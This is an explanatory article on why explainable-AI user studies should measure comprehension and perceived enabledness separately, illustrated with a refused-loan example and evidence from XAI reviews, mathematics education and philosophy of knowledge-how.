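# Comprehension and Perceived Enabledness as Separate Measures of AI Explanations

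## What the two measures are and why explanation studies use both

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers look for two effects of an explanation on the person who receives it, the explainee. Comprehension, or "knowing that", is knowledge about the thing explained that the explainee can put into words. Enabledness, or "knowing how", is the ability to do or decide something with that thing. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) use this term in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*. People can gain one without much of the other, so researchers who measure only one may misjudge what an explanation achieved.

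### One refused loan, four questions

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses loans to Anna and Ben, whose files are identical. Each earns £30,000 a year, has a short credit history and is still paying off two other loans. The bank sends Anna a list of the factors that weighed most heavily against her: income first, then credit history, then existing loans. Ben gets a single sentence: had his income been £45,000, with everything else the same, the bank would have approved him. (The two incomes come from the example with which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced this type of explanation.)

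A researcher could put the same four questions to both of them.

| | Knowledge (comprehension) | Ability (enabledness) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | Tested comprehension: "Which factor counted most heavily against the application?" | Tested enabledness: "A friend with the same file can reapply now on £38,000 or hold out for £45,000. Nothing else in the file will change. Which should the friend do to get the loan?" |
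| **Self-rated** | Self-rated comprehension: "I understand why the system refused the application." (1 to 7) | Perceived enabledness: "I feel able to decide what to do before I apply again." (1 to 7) |

In the top row, the researcher marks the answers against what the system does. In the bottom row, the explainees mark themselves and may be too generous or too harsh.

In the top row, Anna's list answers the comprehension item but doesn't show what income would be enough. Ben's sentence lets him answer the question about the friend but doesn't show whether income counted for more than credit history. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found the same mismatch in a similar case, an application for a higher credit limit. They showed nine people without machine-learning training several explanations, one at a time. For each one they asked, among other things, which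 features had mattered most to the applicant's score and what he could change to raise it. A list of feature contributions supports an answer only to the first question, and a sentence like Ben's only to the second. Participants rarely noticed this. Seven of the nine took the features named in the "what would have to change" explanation to be the most important ones, and three drew advice about what to change from the list of contributions. Nine interviews cannot establish how common such mistakes are, but they do show that the choice of question can determine which explanation does better. A study that asked only about ranking would favour Anna's explanation, and one that asked only about reapplying would favour Ben's.

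### The main kinds of explanation

Anna's list is a feature importance explanation, the most common kind in studies with users. Such explanations appear in 44 of the 73 papers in a systematic review by Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*. One widely used method of computing them divides up the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a reference profile, such as a typical approved customer. The method switches the factors one by one from the reference values to the applicant's and records how much the score changes each time. Because the order of switching affects the result, the method averages each factor's changes over every possible order. That average is the factor's share of the gap.

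Rule-based explanations state the conditions for a decision, such as refusing applicants whose income is below £45,000 and whose credit history is shorter than three years. Twenty of the 73 papers used them. If that were the bank's rule, it would show Ben that he could also wait until his credit history is long enough, an option his sentence leaves out.

Ben's sentence is a counterfactual explanation. In the general form given by Wachter and colleagues, the system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and it would have returned *p*′ if *V* had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant. Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the nearest hypothetical applicant who would get a different result from the model. Somebody has to define "nearest" by deciding, for example, how many pounds of income count as much as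 one year of credit history. Several counterfactuals are usually true, and Wachter and colleagues note that a varied set may help a person more than the single closest one.

In a dialogue, the user asks questions and the system answers with whichever explanation fits. Xuan and colleagues built a system in which a language model identifies what the user wants to know and selects a method, while ordinary code computes the explanation. Dialogue is therefore mostly a way to deliver the other kinds of explanation. If Anna asked such a system what she should change, it could give her the sentence that Ben received.

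### Why one score is not enough

An outcome measure is what a study records from its participants to judge an explanation, such as test answers, ratings, or errors on a task. Any of these can mislead when used alone.

The experiment in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) measured task performance by how far people's forecasts of bicycle rentals, made with a model's help, fell from the true counts. Someone with good intuitions about when people cycle might do well without having learned anything about the model, so the experiment also included single-choice questions about how the model works and where it makes large errors. Similarly, in the loan example, a participant who once worked in a bank might give the friend sound advice without reading any explanation.

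Knowledge of the explanation has the opposite weakness, because people may understand an explanation accurately and still be misled about what to change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example. A lender's model measures risk as the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but either one without the other adds nothing. Past missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The averaging method described above assigns 2 of the joint 4 points to each factor, so a notice that names the top two reasons will name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. An applicant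 could score full marks on a test of comprehension of this notice and still work on a factor that lowers the risk less.

Self-ratings do not avoid the difficulty. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment on choosing when to claim a US state pension. People rated empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones, although the useful ones led to better test performance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced a model. Which method came out best depended on whether the measure was participants' own reports, their performance on tasks or metrics computed without any people. With only one type of measure, the comparison would have produced a clear winner without revealing this disagreement.

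### What the explanation is for

The most important measure depends on the purpose of the explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the content of an explanation could depend on what it is meant to help people affected by an automated decision do, beyond understanding the decision. They separated three aims: understanding why the system reached a decision, contesting it, and changing something to get a better result next time.

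Tested comprehension is the measure that matters for the first aim. Anna understands the refusal if she can correctly say what led to it. Her own rating of how well she understands can't replace the test, but it is also worth collecting, because a person who understands the reasons but feels baffled may keep asking for them.

To contest a decision, a person needs to know which data mattered and be able to turn that knowledge into an objection. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that she was refused because of low income, and who can then object that the lender's figure for her income is wrong or incomplete. Without that explanation, she might have to check everything the lender holds about her, which could run to tens of thousands of items. A researcher could test whether participants can turn an explanation into an objection by planting a false income figure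 in the file and seeing whether they identify it as grounds for a complaint. Perceived enabledness probably matters too, because complaining is voluntary and an applicant who doubts she can do it may never start.

When an explanation is meant to help people change an outcome, a study mainly needs to test enabledness, and a factual question is a poor substitute. Ben can correctly answer that an income of £45,000 would have got him the loan. But if he reaches £45,000 by moving to a new employer, the move also resets his length of employment, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. If the model counts that as well, the bank may refuse him again. Wachter and colleagues concede that links between variables can make a counterfactual less useful as a guide to future behaviour. A scenario question that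 included the job change would test whether Ben foresaw the possible refusal.

The law on credit decisions mixes these aims. Since 1976, US lenders have had to give refused applicants their "principal reasons", and the notices look much like Anna's list. According to the official interpretation, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In an example that Barocas and colleagues quote from it, a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". But one purpose of the notices is to help people learn where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors. The required content therefore belongs in the knowledge column of the table, though part of the purpose belongs in the ability column. Shanklin and colleagues report that the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025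 and amended the underlying regulation in 2026, but left the notification requirements in place.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right of this kind. According to the court, the right's main purpose is to let people express their point of view on the decision and contest it, which they cannot fully do unless they understand the reasons. Giving them a complex formula does not satisfy the right, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. That kind of explanation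 is close to Ben's sentence. On this reading, comprehension matters because it helps people contest the decision, so a test of comprehension alone could not show that an explanation had served its legal purpose.

### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

Most XAI papers measure none of the four cells. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large publication database and found 18,254 XAI papers, of which 128 (0.7%) had tested an explanation with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search selected papers by the words in their titles and abstracts and would have missed user studies that the abstracts did not mention. Even a tenfold undercount would leave it at 7%. Many of the 128 papers asked participants little more than whether they thought the explanation was explainable,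 yes or no, which measures neither what they knew nor what they could do.

In their review, Kim and colleagues looked more closely at studies that did involve people. They covered work up to November 2023 and left out systems that work on images. The 73 papers they reviewed describe 77 user studies, all of which compared at least two conditions, such as an explanation against none. Across these studies, they counted 30 qualities that researchers had treated as part of a meaningful explanation. Eleven concern the explanation itself, with "understandable" and "actionable" listed separately. Another 17 concern the experience of working with the AI system, including trust in it and a sense of control over it. The remaining two, task performance and the discovery of new insights, concern results.

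Of the 77 studies, 46 measured trust, making it the most commonly measured quality. Understanding of the AI system came second with 31, and task performance fourth with 20. The first two figures are probably inflated, since "trust" and "understandable" were among the search terms used to find papers for the review.

Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that at least one other study in the sample also used. The nine shared frameworks covered satisfaction, trust, workload, technology acceptance, engagement, user experience and usability. None was a factual test of what people learned or a scale devoted to how able people feel to act. Scores were not necessarily comparable even when studies shared a framework. Four studies used the same scale for satisfaction with explanations, but none used it in its original form. Two kept eight of its nine items, one kept five and changed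 the number of answer options, and the fourth did not report which items it had used.

Studies also use the word "understanding" for different measures. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the questions that medical studies have asked to measure it. Some are ratings, such as "Explanations are easily understandable". Another asks participants to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, which is a test with right and wrong answers. These belong in different rows of the loan table, and a reader who sees only that an explanation "improved understanding" cannot tell which row applies. Some papers do not report their measures at all, which *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists among the weaknesses of the user studies it surveyed.

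This limits what we can conclude from comparing studies. If one team found that lists like Anna's help loan applicants and another found that they do not, the applicants or the banks might differ, or the teams might have asked different questions and used the same name for what they measured.

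## How knowing that and knowing how depend on each other

Buschmeier and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Cognitive Systems Research*, 2025) argue that knowing that and knowing how need each other, though one can develop faster for a while. If they are right, a study can't always test one and infer the other. Their model is meant as much for everyday explanations, such as a teacher explaining a grammar rule or a friend explaining a board game, as for explanations of AI. The article is conceptual and has no measurements, so the evidence for and against the model comes mostly from other fields.

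### Two types of understanding, each from shallow to deep

Comprehension and enabledness can each be shallow or deep. Buschmeier and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-line program that prints the song "99 Bottles". The program sets a counter to 99, then enters a while-loop, a block of code that repeats as long as a condition holds. Here the condition is that the counter is above zero. Each pass prints one verse and lowers the counter by one just before the verse's last line.

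A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines inside the loop repeat while the counter is above zero. Deep comprehension includes seeing that the loop eventually stops because it changes the number its condition checks. It also includes noticing that the program will print "1 bottles", and realising that the same kind of loop could retry a download over a bad connection until the whole file has arrived. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77 bottles or count down in twos. Fixing "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness, because the programmer has to rearrange lines and combine several loops.

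Counting down in twos also shows why the two types are hard to keep apart, although this point isn't in the paper. From 99, the counter eventually reaches 1, which is still above zero, so the loop runs once more, lowers the counter to −1 and ends the song with "-1 bottles". Almost anybody can make the edit, but foreseeing the result requires knowing when the computer checks the condition.

Crossing the two types with the two depths gives four combinations.

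| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow comprehension** | A beginner who can make a loop run exactly three times but doesn't know that the condition can compare two changing values | A self-taught programmer who gets the conditions right from experience but has no training in the logic behind them |
| **Deep comprehension** | A programmer who fully grasps the stopping condition but can't write it in recursive form, where a procedure calls itself | A programmer who writes the right condition without effort, fits it to the task and the language, and knows why it works |

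The boxes simplify a continuous scale, and the depth a person needs depends on their goal. Ben may want only the £45,000 figure, and a lecture on credit scoring would annoy him.

Buschmeier and colleagues built the model from two classifications in educational research. In *Types and qualities of knowledge* (1996), de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler separated conceptual knowledge (facts, concepts and principles) from procedural knowledge (actions that turn one state of a problem into another). They also described qualities that either type can have, such as how deep, well organised and automatic it is. The second classification is the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for setting learning goals. It combines factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive knowledge with six mental processes that range from remembering to creating. Buschmeier and colleagues assigned factual and conceptual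 knowledge to comprehension and procedural knowledge to enabledness, and used the six processes to describe depth. They left out metacognitive knowledge, which is knowledge about one's own thinking.

### Agency as the joint result

People with at least a moderate degree of both types of understanding have what Buschmeier and colleagues call agency, roughly the ability to control their surroundings and adapt them to their own goals. Their example is a bank client whose loan request was turned down by an automated system. She asks how a different income, amount or repayment period would have affected the decision. From the answers she learns that the inputs are connected and that small changes to several of them may work better than one large change. By trying more combinations, she learns to predict the system's decisions and finds out which loans she could get and which of her circumstances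 she could change. Buschmeier and colleagues note that to do this she must already know how to read such explanations and question the system methodically.

The substance of the claim about agency depends on how agency is defined. Of the many definitions the paper collects, some require a person to reflect on her actions and account for them, while others require only some control over her own behaviour and some effect on others. In the paper's language example, a speaker has agency in English only if she can also give reasons for her choice of words. Agency then requires comprehension by definition. Under a looser definition, a native speaker who gets her way in every conversation has plenty of agency even if she can't explain any of the grammar. A study testing the claim would need a separate measure of agency, such as whether applicants go on to obtain better terms.

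### Three courses that learning can take

Buschmeier and colleagues sketch three ways in which ability can grow while knowledge does something else.

Automation is one process that links knowing that and knowing how. A learner driver starts with instructions she could repeat aloud. With practice she merges several steps into one routine and stops needing the instructions, and years later she may struggle to teach anyone else. The authors expect comprehension to rise and fall during this process, and sometimes to fall as skill grows, because knowledge that has become part of a routine is harder to reach. Their example is fluent bilinguals, who switch languages by rules they no longer notice. A recall test could not show whether such people have lost the knowledge or only their access to it.

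Ability can also rise because of outside help. Someone who can't program may run a ready-made script by pasting the right commands into the right place, and may even manage it again in a slightly different situation. A colleague, a web search or a chatbot can help in the same way. This help doesn't improve comprehension unless it includes further explanation. The authors think such help can raise ability only so far, because choosing the best source and asking it a precise question already takes some grasp of the problem. They count skilled use of such help as a form of enabledness and would allow it in a test. A researcher who takes the chatbot away before the test is therefore measuring something narrower than "knowing how" as the authors define it.

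In the remaining course, comprehension catches up late and in steps. A learner of English fills in missing forms of "to be" and missing "-ing" endings with only a rough idea of what the tense expresses. This practice gives her examples that later explanations can build on. The paper compares this with bootstrapping, a term from research on child language for how progress at one level, such as sounds, helps a child with another, such as grammar. The effect is expected to run in both directions. Practice with loops should deepen a novice programmer's understanding of them, and learning more about programming languages should improve the loops she writes. But a novice who only experiments may also settle on a wrong idea of how a loop works.

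### Inert knowledge

In the reverse mismatch, people have knowledge but don't use it. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Buschmeier and colleagues describe someone who knows all about spinning wheels, fibres and twist but has no feel for how fast to draw out the wool, and so cannot spin a usable thread.

Renkl, Gruber and colleagues (1994), in *Hilft Wissen bei der Identifikation und Kontrolle eines komplexen ökonomischen Systems?*, tested for it with a simulated jeans factory. Eighteen business students who had finished or were about to finish their degree, and 17 students of psychology and education, ran the factory against one competitor. Each simulated month they set a price and a production quantity to make as much profit as possible. Beforehand, the researchers taught all participants the basic economic terms, tested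 that both groups knew them, and gave everyone half an hour to explore the simulation. To measure knowledge, they asked each participant to explain to an imaginary third person how to make a profit, and scored how many relevant concepts and connections the explanation contained and how detailed and coherent it was.

The business students earned 401,000 Deutschmarks on average, and the novices earned 804,000. The two groups' explanations were about level before the run (2.72 for the business students and 2.59 for the novices), but afterwards the business students' were better (3.90 against 3.04). The researchers concluded that the business students were better at talking about the problem but not at solving it. Profit did not correlate significantly with the quality of the explanations in either group.

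That last result is weaker than it sounds, because with groups this small a correlation had to exceed about 0.4 to count as significant, even at the lenient threshold the researchers chose, and profits from some 20 minutes of play varied enormously within each group. The reversal in profit is harder to dismiss. Running the factory also improved the explanations in both groups, most of all among the people who already knew more economics, which is evidence of dependence between the two kinds of knowledge.

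A German review, *Träges Wissen* (1996), sorts the proposed causes of inert knowledge into three kinds. People may have the knowledge in usable form but fail to call on it, for example because they don't monitor their own thinking. The knowledge may be in the wrong form, as when the spinner has facts about twist but no routine for her hands. Or there may be no failure to explain, because all knowledge is tied to the situation in which a person acquired it and we shouldn't expect it to carry over to others. Buschmeier and colleagues add that people may see no benefit in using what they know, or may not recognise the occasions for it. These causes call for different remedies. A reminder on the form might be enough if Anna knows what counted against her but doesn't think of it when she fills in the next application, but it won't help if she has never learned how to turn a list of factors into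 a plan.

### How rare are large mismatches?

Buschmeier and colleagues regard extreme mismatches as rare. For great skill with almost no knowledge, this follows partly from their definition of deep enabledness, which requires that a person can use it flexibly in new settings. That excludes anything learned by rote, and choosing well in a new setting already takes some knowledge. They also limit the claim to complex actions that people learn from explanations. Without that limit, the claim would be false. In one of their own examples, native speakers of English choose correctly between "I work" and "I am working" but often can't say why. They are less consistent about great knowledge with almost no skill, which they first call rare and then describe as a frequent and persistent problem in education.

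The best evidence on dependence comes from school mathematics, where researchers have long measured both types of knowledge in the same pupils. D'Erchie, Forsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminant validity and interrelations of conceptual and procedural knowledge*, gave 571 German pupils aged about 15 written tests on fractions and algebra. In tests of this kind, placing a fraction on a number line measures conceptual knowledge and adding two fractions measures procedural knowledge. The researchers compared statistical models with different numbers of underlying kinds of knowledge. The model with four kinds, conceptual and procedural for each topic, fitted the answers best, even though the two types correlated highly within each topic. So pupils who have more of one type tend to have more of the other, but careful testing can still measure the two separately.

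Conceptual and procedural knowledge seem to influence each other. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that each supports the other, although some researchers had disputed that procedural knowledge supports conceptual knowledge. Dlugosch (2023), in *Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, pooled studies that had measured both types at two points in time and also found them interrelated. D'Erchie and colleagues give the example of a pupil who solves equations by mechanically doing the same thing to both sides, comes to see why this keeps the sides equal, and can then handle an equation with variables on both sides.

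Other findings show a looser connection. *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions* cites earlier work in which children often carried out calculations without knowing why. *Fostering Formal Commutativity Knowledge with Approximate Arithmetic* measured whether 57 third graders used the rule that order doesn't matter in addition, and whether they recognised it in a judgement task. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.10. The measure of use was a difference between two scores, which tends to be noisy, so the true link may be stronger.

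These results don't transfer directly to explanations of AI. Pupils of 15 have practised fractions for years, and D'Erchie and colleagues suggest that the high correlations may arise partly because schools teach concepts and procedures close together. They also cite an earlier algebra study in which the two types of knowledge correlated less before instruction than after it. A loan applicant who reads one notice once is much more like a pupil before instruction, so mismatches should, if anything, be more common in XAI studies than the word "rare" suggests.

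### If all evidence of comprehension is performance

Buschmeier and colleagues also write that comprehension becomes observable only through abilities, and therefore through forms of enabledness, which seems to make it difficult to measure the two separately. When Anna answers the question about which factor counted most, she reads, recalls and chooses. Any test of her knowledge would require some performance of this kind.

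A comprehension score therefore can't be treated as a pure measure of what somebody knows. Slow readers may lose marks on both the factual items and the scenario about the friend, which would make the two scores correlate for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Separate scores can still be useful. Every item in the mathematics tests was a performance with pen and paper, yet the items fell into distinct groups. The measures differ in the kind of task they use, so researchers have to justify their choice of tasks.

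Knowing that and knowing how do not correspond to talking and acting. D'Erchie and colleagues describe an earlier fractions study in which researchers counted putting a procedure into words as procedural knowledge. In the jeans factory, Renkl's team asked people to explain how to make a profit and treated the answers as a measure of declarative knowledge, the kind people can state. People can also comprehend something they cannot put into words. Buschmeier and colleagues cite studies of children who could neither solve a mathematical problem nor explain it, but whose hand gestures contained relevant information. A written test would not have distinguished these children from classmates who understood nothing, yet they were more likely than others to benefit from further teaching.

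The authors propose pairing a task with a questionnaire. If people complete the task but can't say how or why, their comprehension is probably shallow or possibly still forming. Researchers can judge the depth of enabledness by comparing tasks that closely resemble the explanation with tasks that differ from it.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

The terms "knowing that" and "knowing how" come from Gilbert Ryle, and philosophers still argue about whether they name two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main arguments for the distinction. One is that if a person had to consider some truth before every intelligent act, she could never begin, because considering a truth can also be done well or badly and so would require considering another truth first. Ryle also denied that a stupid player could become clever just by being told some set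 of truths.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. They answer the regress by noting that people can use what they know without deliberately considering it, as when someone opens a door while thinking about something else. One objection is that a beginner can watch a swimmer, learn from the instructor that she could swim in that way too, and still be unable to swim. Defenders of the view respond that she knows the relevant fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this response does not solve the problem, and other critics suspect that "in a practical way" just means "knowing how".

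Both sides cite HM, a patient who could form no new memories of facts after brain surgery. Over ten trials he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, which looks like skill without knowledge. But he had to be given the instructions again before each trial.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, the beginner at the pool would pass a factual test and fail a practical one, so researchers would still need both tests. More useful to them than this dispute is the distinction between knowing how and being able, which a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects many philosophers have missed. On one common view, a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can. Similarly, Ben may know exactly how to get the loan but have no means of earning £45,000. He would count as enabled on the question about the friend, but not in a study that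 followed him for a year and counted approvals.

### When the scores should diverge

Buschmeier and colleagues don't list predictions for XAI studies, but several follow from the model:

- Among people with long practice, task scores should go on rising while answers to factual items stall or get worse. A loan officer who has seen thousands of a system's decisions may anticipate them well and explain them badly.
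- When people have help during the task, their task scores should rise with little change in comprehension, and much of the gain should vanish if the researchers remove the help.
- Just after hands-on exploration, comprehension should lag behind ability, and after further explanation the gap should narrow. A study with a single immediate test would record only the gap.
- After an explanation that consists of facts alone, comprehension should rise with little gain on tasks, above all when people get no practice and no hint about when the facts apply. Anna's list is an explanation of this kind.

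Differences in depth complicate all four. Recalling the top factor on a list requires only shallow comprehension, while advising a friend with an unfamiliar file requires deep enabledness. People who pass the first test and fail the second may do so because the second is harder, so a fair comparison would use tests of equal depth.

The model is also hard to refute, because almost any pattern of scores fits one of the courses in hindsight. A study can test it only if the researchers say in advance which course they expect. The strongest evidence against the model would be newcomers who, after one explanation and without help, handled unfamiliar cases well but could not answer basic factual questions. Neither outside help nor skill made automatic by practice could explain that result.

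These predictions concern what people can actually do. The model does not cover perceived enabledness, because rating oneself depends on knowledge about one's own thinking, which the authors set aside. They warn, however, that people's sense of having understood can differ from what they have understood. For example, supervisors of dental students watch how a student moves to look into a patient's mouth, because the movements may show that a student who claims to understand a procedure does not. The authors also suspect that people misjudge their comprehension more than their enabledness. They give no data for this, but one possible reason is that a failed attempt at a task is hard to overlook, while a mistaken belief about how a system works can go unnoticed for years.

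## Measuring comprehension with tests and self-ratings

Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Mental Models* that most studies of explanations either test people's comprehension or ask them to rate it, but not both. The choice matters because the two measures often give different results. People overrate what they know, and many tests cover only part of what there is to understand.

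### True or false

A simple comprehension test is a list of statements that people mark as correct or incorrect. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had people chat with a language model about the board game Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle, and then judge 14 statements about that topic. One of the statements on sleep was that a complete cycle lasts about 60 minutes. (It lasts about 90.)

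Such items are quick to answer and mark, and 14 of them can cover a small topic fairly evenly. But somebody who knows nothing will get about seven right, so researchers have to allow for guessing. It is also hard to tell why someone answered wrongly, because a person who firmly believes in the 60-minute cycle and a person who has never thought about it may tick the same box.

Fichtel's team gave the test only after the chat, because people who had seen the questions beforehand would have known what to look for. The scores therefore also reflect what people already knew about sleep or black holes. The researchers acknowledge that measuring what people learned from the chat would require two different tests of equal difficulty, one before and one after.

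### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers can also ask people to predict the system's output for a case they haven't seen, a format known as forward simulation. In the loan example, a question might be: "Carla earns £50,000 but has no credit history. Will the system approve her?" People can't answer this by repeating the explanation's wording, so it tests whether they can apply what they know about the system.

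People may predict a system's decisions correctly without understanding them. If a bank's system refuses eight applicants out of ten, a person who always predicts refusal will be right 80% of the time. High scores from people with long practice may also reflect enabledness more than comprehension.

The explanation may also give no basis for a prediction. Anna's list puts income first, so she might expect Carla to get the loan, but the list describes only Anna's own refusal. In the nine interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues asked people to predict a second applicant's score using only explanations of the first applicant's score. Some of these explanations were curves showing how the first applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. All nine participants assumed that the trends would hold for other applicants too. A researcher who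 marked only the predictions would have given credit for any that happened to be close to the true score.

### What an explanation leaves out

Comprehension includes knowing when an explanation can't settle a question, and a test can measure this. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating explanations by measuring comprehension, confidence (how certain people are of their own understanding) and contentment (how reliable and informative they find the explanation). It defines good comprehension as knowing both what information an explanation offers and what it lacks. People can fail by misreading what is there or by not noticing what is missing.

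The sample items concern a loan refusal that the explanation attributes to an income of €42,000. One item is "Income was the strongest factor in this specific loan application." Another is "Increasing the monthly loan repayment to €400 will change the automated decision." The possible answers are "true", "false", "can't say" and "don't know". The right answer to the second item is "can't say", because the explanation doesn't mention repayments. "Don't know" is for people who are unsure. Without that option, the test would not distinguish them from people who noticed that the explanation leaves out repayments.

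The first item is harder to mark than it looks. The intended answer is presumably "true", but a strict reader could object that an explanation that gives only one reason doesn't rank it against any others. Researchers who write items like this have to decide exactly what follows from an explanation, which they don't need to do if they only ask people to repeat it.

The gaps matter in practice. Ben could take the sentence he read to mean that income was the most important factor and still get full marks on a test limited to the sentence's contents. If he then complained that the bank gives too much weight to income, nothing he had read would support the complaint.

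The 2023 paper set out a plan but had no results. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) carried out much of that plan with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about models that classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation, one at a time, and judged two statements about each. One statement was true or false according to the explanation. The other concerned something the explanation did not cover, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

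For the first kind of statement, accuracy depended heavily on the type of explanation:

- 85% for a chart of how two measurements together affect one person's result
- 68% for a bar chart of feature importance
- 53% for a counterfactual sentence
- 50% for the complete model, shown as an equation or a decision tree

People did best on the missing information with the counterfactual sentence, but even then only 39% were right. Guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right. People who did well on the first kind of statement did no better than others on the second, so a researcher can't infer one score from the other.

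Each of these percentages is based on one kind of statement per explanation, so the wording of the statements may account for some of the differences between explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Test-takers usually expect questions to have answers, so some participants may have picked "true" or "false" out of habit, without being convinced.

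Participants rated their certainty about each answer from 0 to 100, and the ratings suggest that many were convinced of their answers. On questions about what an explanation contained, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. On questions about what was missing, this pattern reversed for feature importance and for the complete model. Participants also found the two charts easier to understand than the counterfactual sentence, although they were more likely to read things into the charts that weren't there. Ratings of ease matched how well people understood the contents but did not indicate whether they misunderstood what was missing.

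### Asking people how well they understand

People usually rate their own comprehension by marking how much they agree with a statement. For the topic of sleep, Fichtel and colleagues used statements such as "I understand what the sleep stages of a sleep cycle are" and "I can explain the sleep stages of a sleep cycle". The second measures comprehension rather than perceived enabledness, despite the words "I can", because putting knowledge into words counts as comprehension. A statement about being able to sleep better would measure perceived enabledness.

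The same questionnaire included "I know a lot about sleep cycles", which leaves people to decide what counts as a lot. A nurse and a student with equal knowledge may answer differently because they compare themselves with different people. Fichtel's team asked the same people before and after an explanation, which reduces this problem, but only if each person keeps the same standard. Someone who learns a good deal about sleep, including how much there is to know, may rate herself no higher than before.

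On other items, people rate the explanation rather than themselves, for example on how easy it was to understand. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire, combines an item on understanding with items on other qualities. Confidence ratings for single answers are easier to check because the researcher can compare each rating with its answer.

Some studies collect only self-ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps that explained AI models, including one for credit risk and one for faults in circuit boards. Each person saw all seven both with and without a text about them written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. Each time, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.61 without the texts and 3.96 with them, and ratings rose in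 all seven scenarios. In an earlier run with 63 people and texts from an older model, ratings rose by a similar 0.43 points.

Since the same people rated the same charts both ways, the result is good evidence that the texts made people feel they understood more, but it can't establish that their understanding improved, because nobody asked them questions with right and wrong answers. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding.

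Two details of the experiment leave that possibility open. Each text had six parts, but participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time on the chart. Rated understanding rose most in the circuit-board scenario, where the text ended with the results of a study in which such heatmaps had helped inspectors find more faults. That result is a reason to trust the heatmap, but it does not explain how the model works. A few factual questions about each chart, including some that the chart could not answer, would have helped distinguish a real gain in understanding from an illusory one.

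### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of ordinary objects. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write down step by step how each device works and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People know what a device does and can picture it working, and they mistake this for knowledge of the mechanism until they have to explain it.

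The ratings did not fall in this way for everyday procedures. This fits Buschmeier and colleagues' suspicion that people misjudge their comprehension more than their enabledness. But most people have carried out everyday procedures often enough to know whether they can, and an applicant who has read one notice from a bank has no such experience.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explanations of AI, before language models commonly wrote such explanations. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online alone. A spreadsheet-like display showed them how much each factor had contributed to a model's predictions about whether borrowers would default. Each explanation covered a single prediction, and participants had to work out how the model behaves in general from these explanations. Participants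 felt they understood the model less well when the researchers examined their understanding.

This complicates study design because a comprehension test is itself an examination of this kind. Fichtel and colleagues collected self-ratings after the chat but before the test, while Xuan and colleagues collected them after the test in the *Explanation Navigator* experiment. People who have just struggled through ten questions may give lower ratings than people who know equally little but haven't yet been tested. Comparing average ratings from studies that asked at different points is therefore risky. A researcher who wants better-informed ratings can have people write out an explanation first, as Rozenblit and Keil did.

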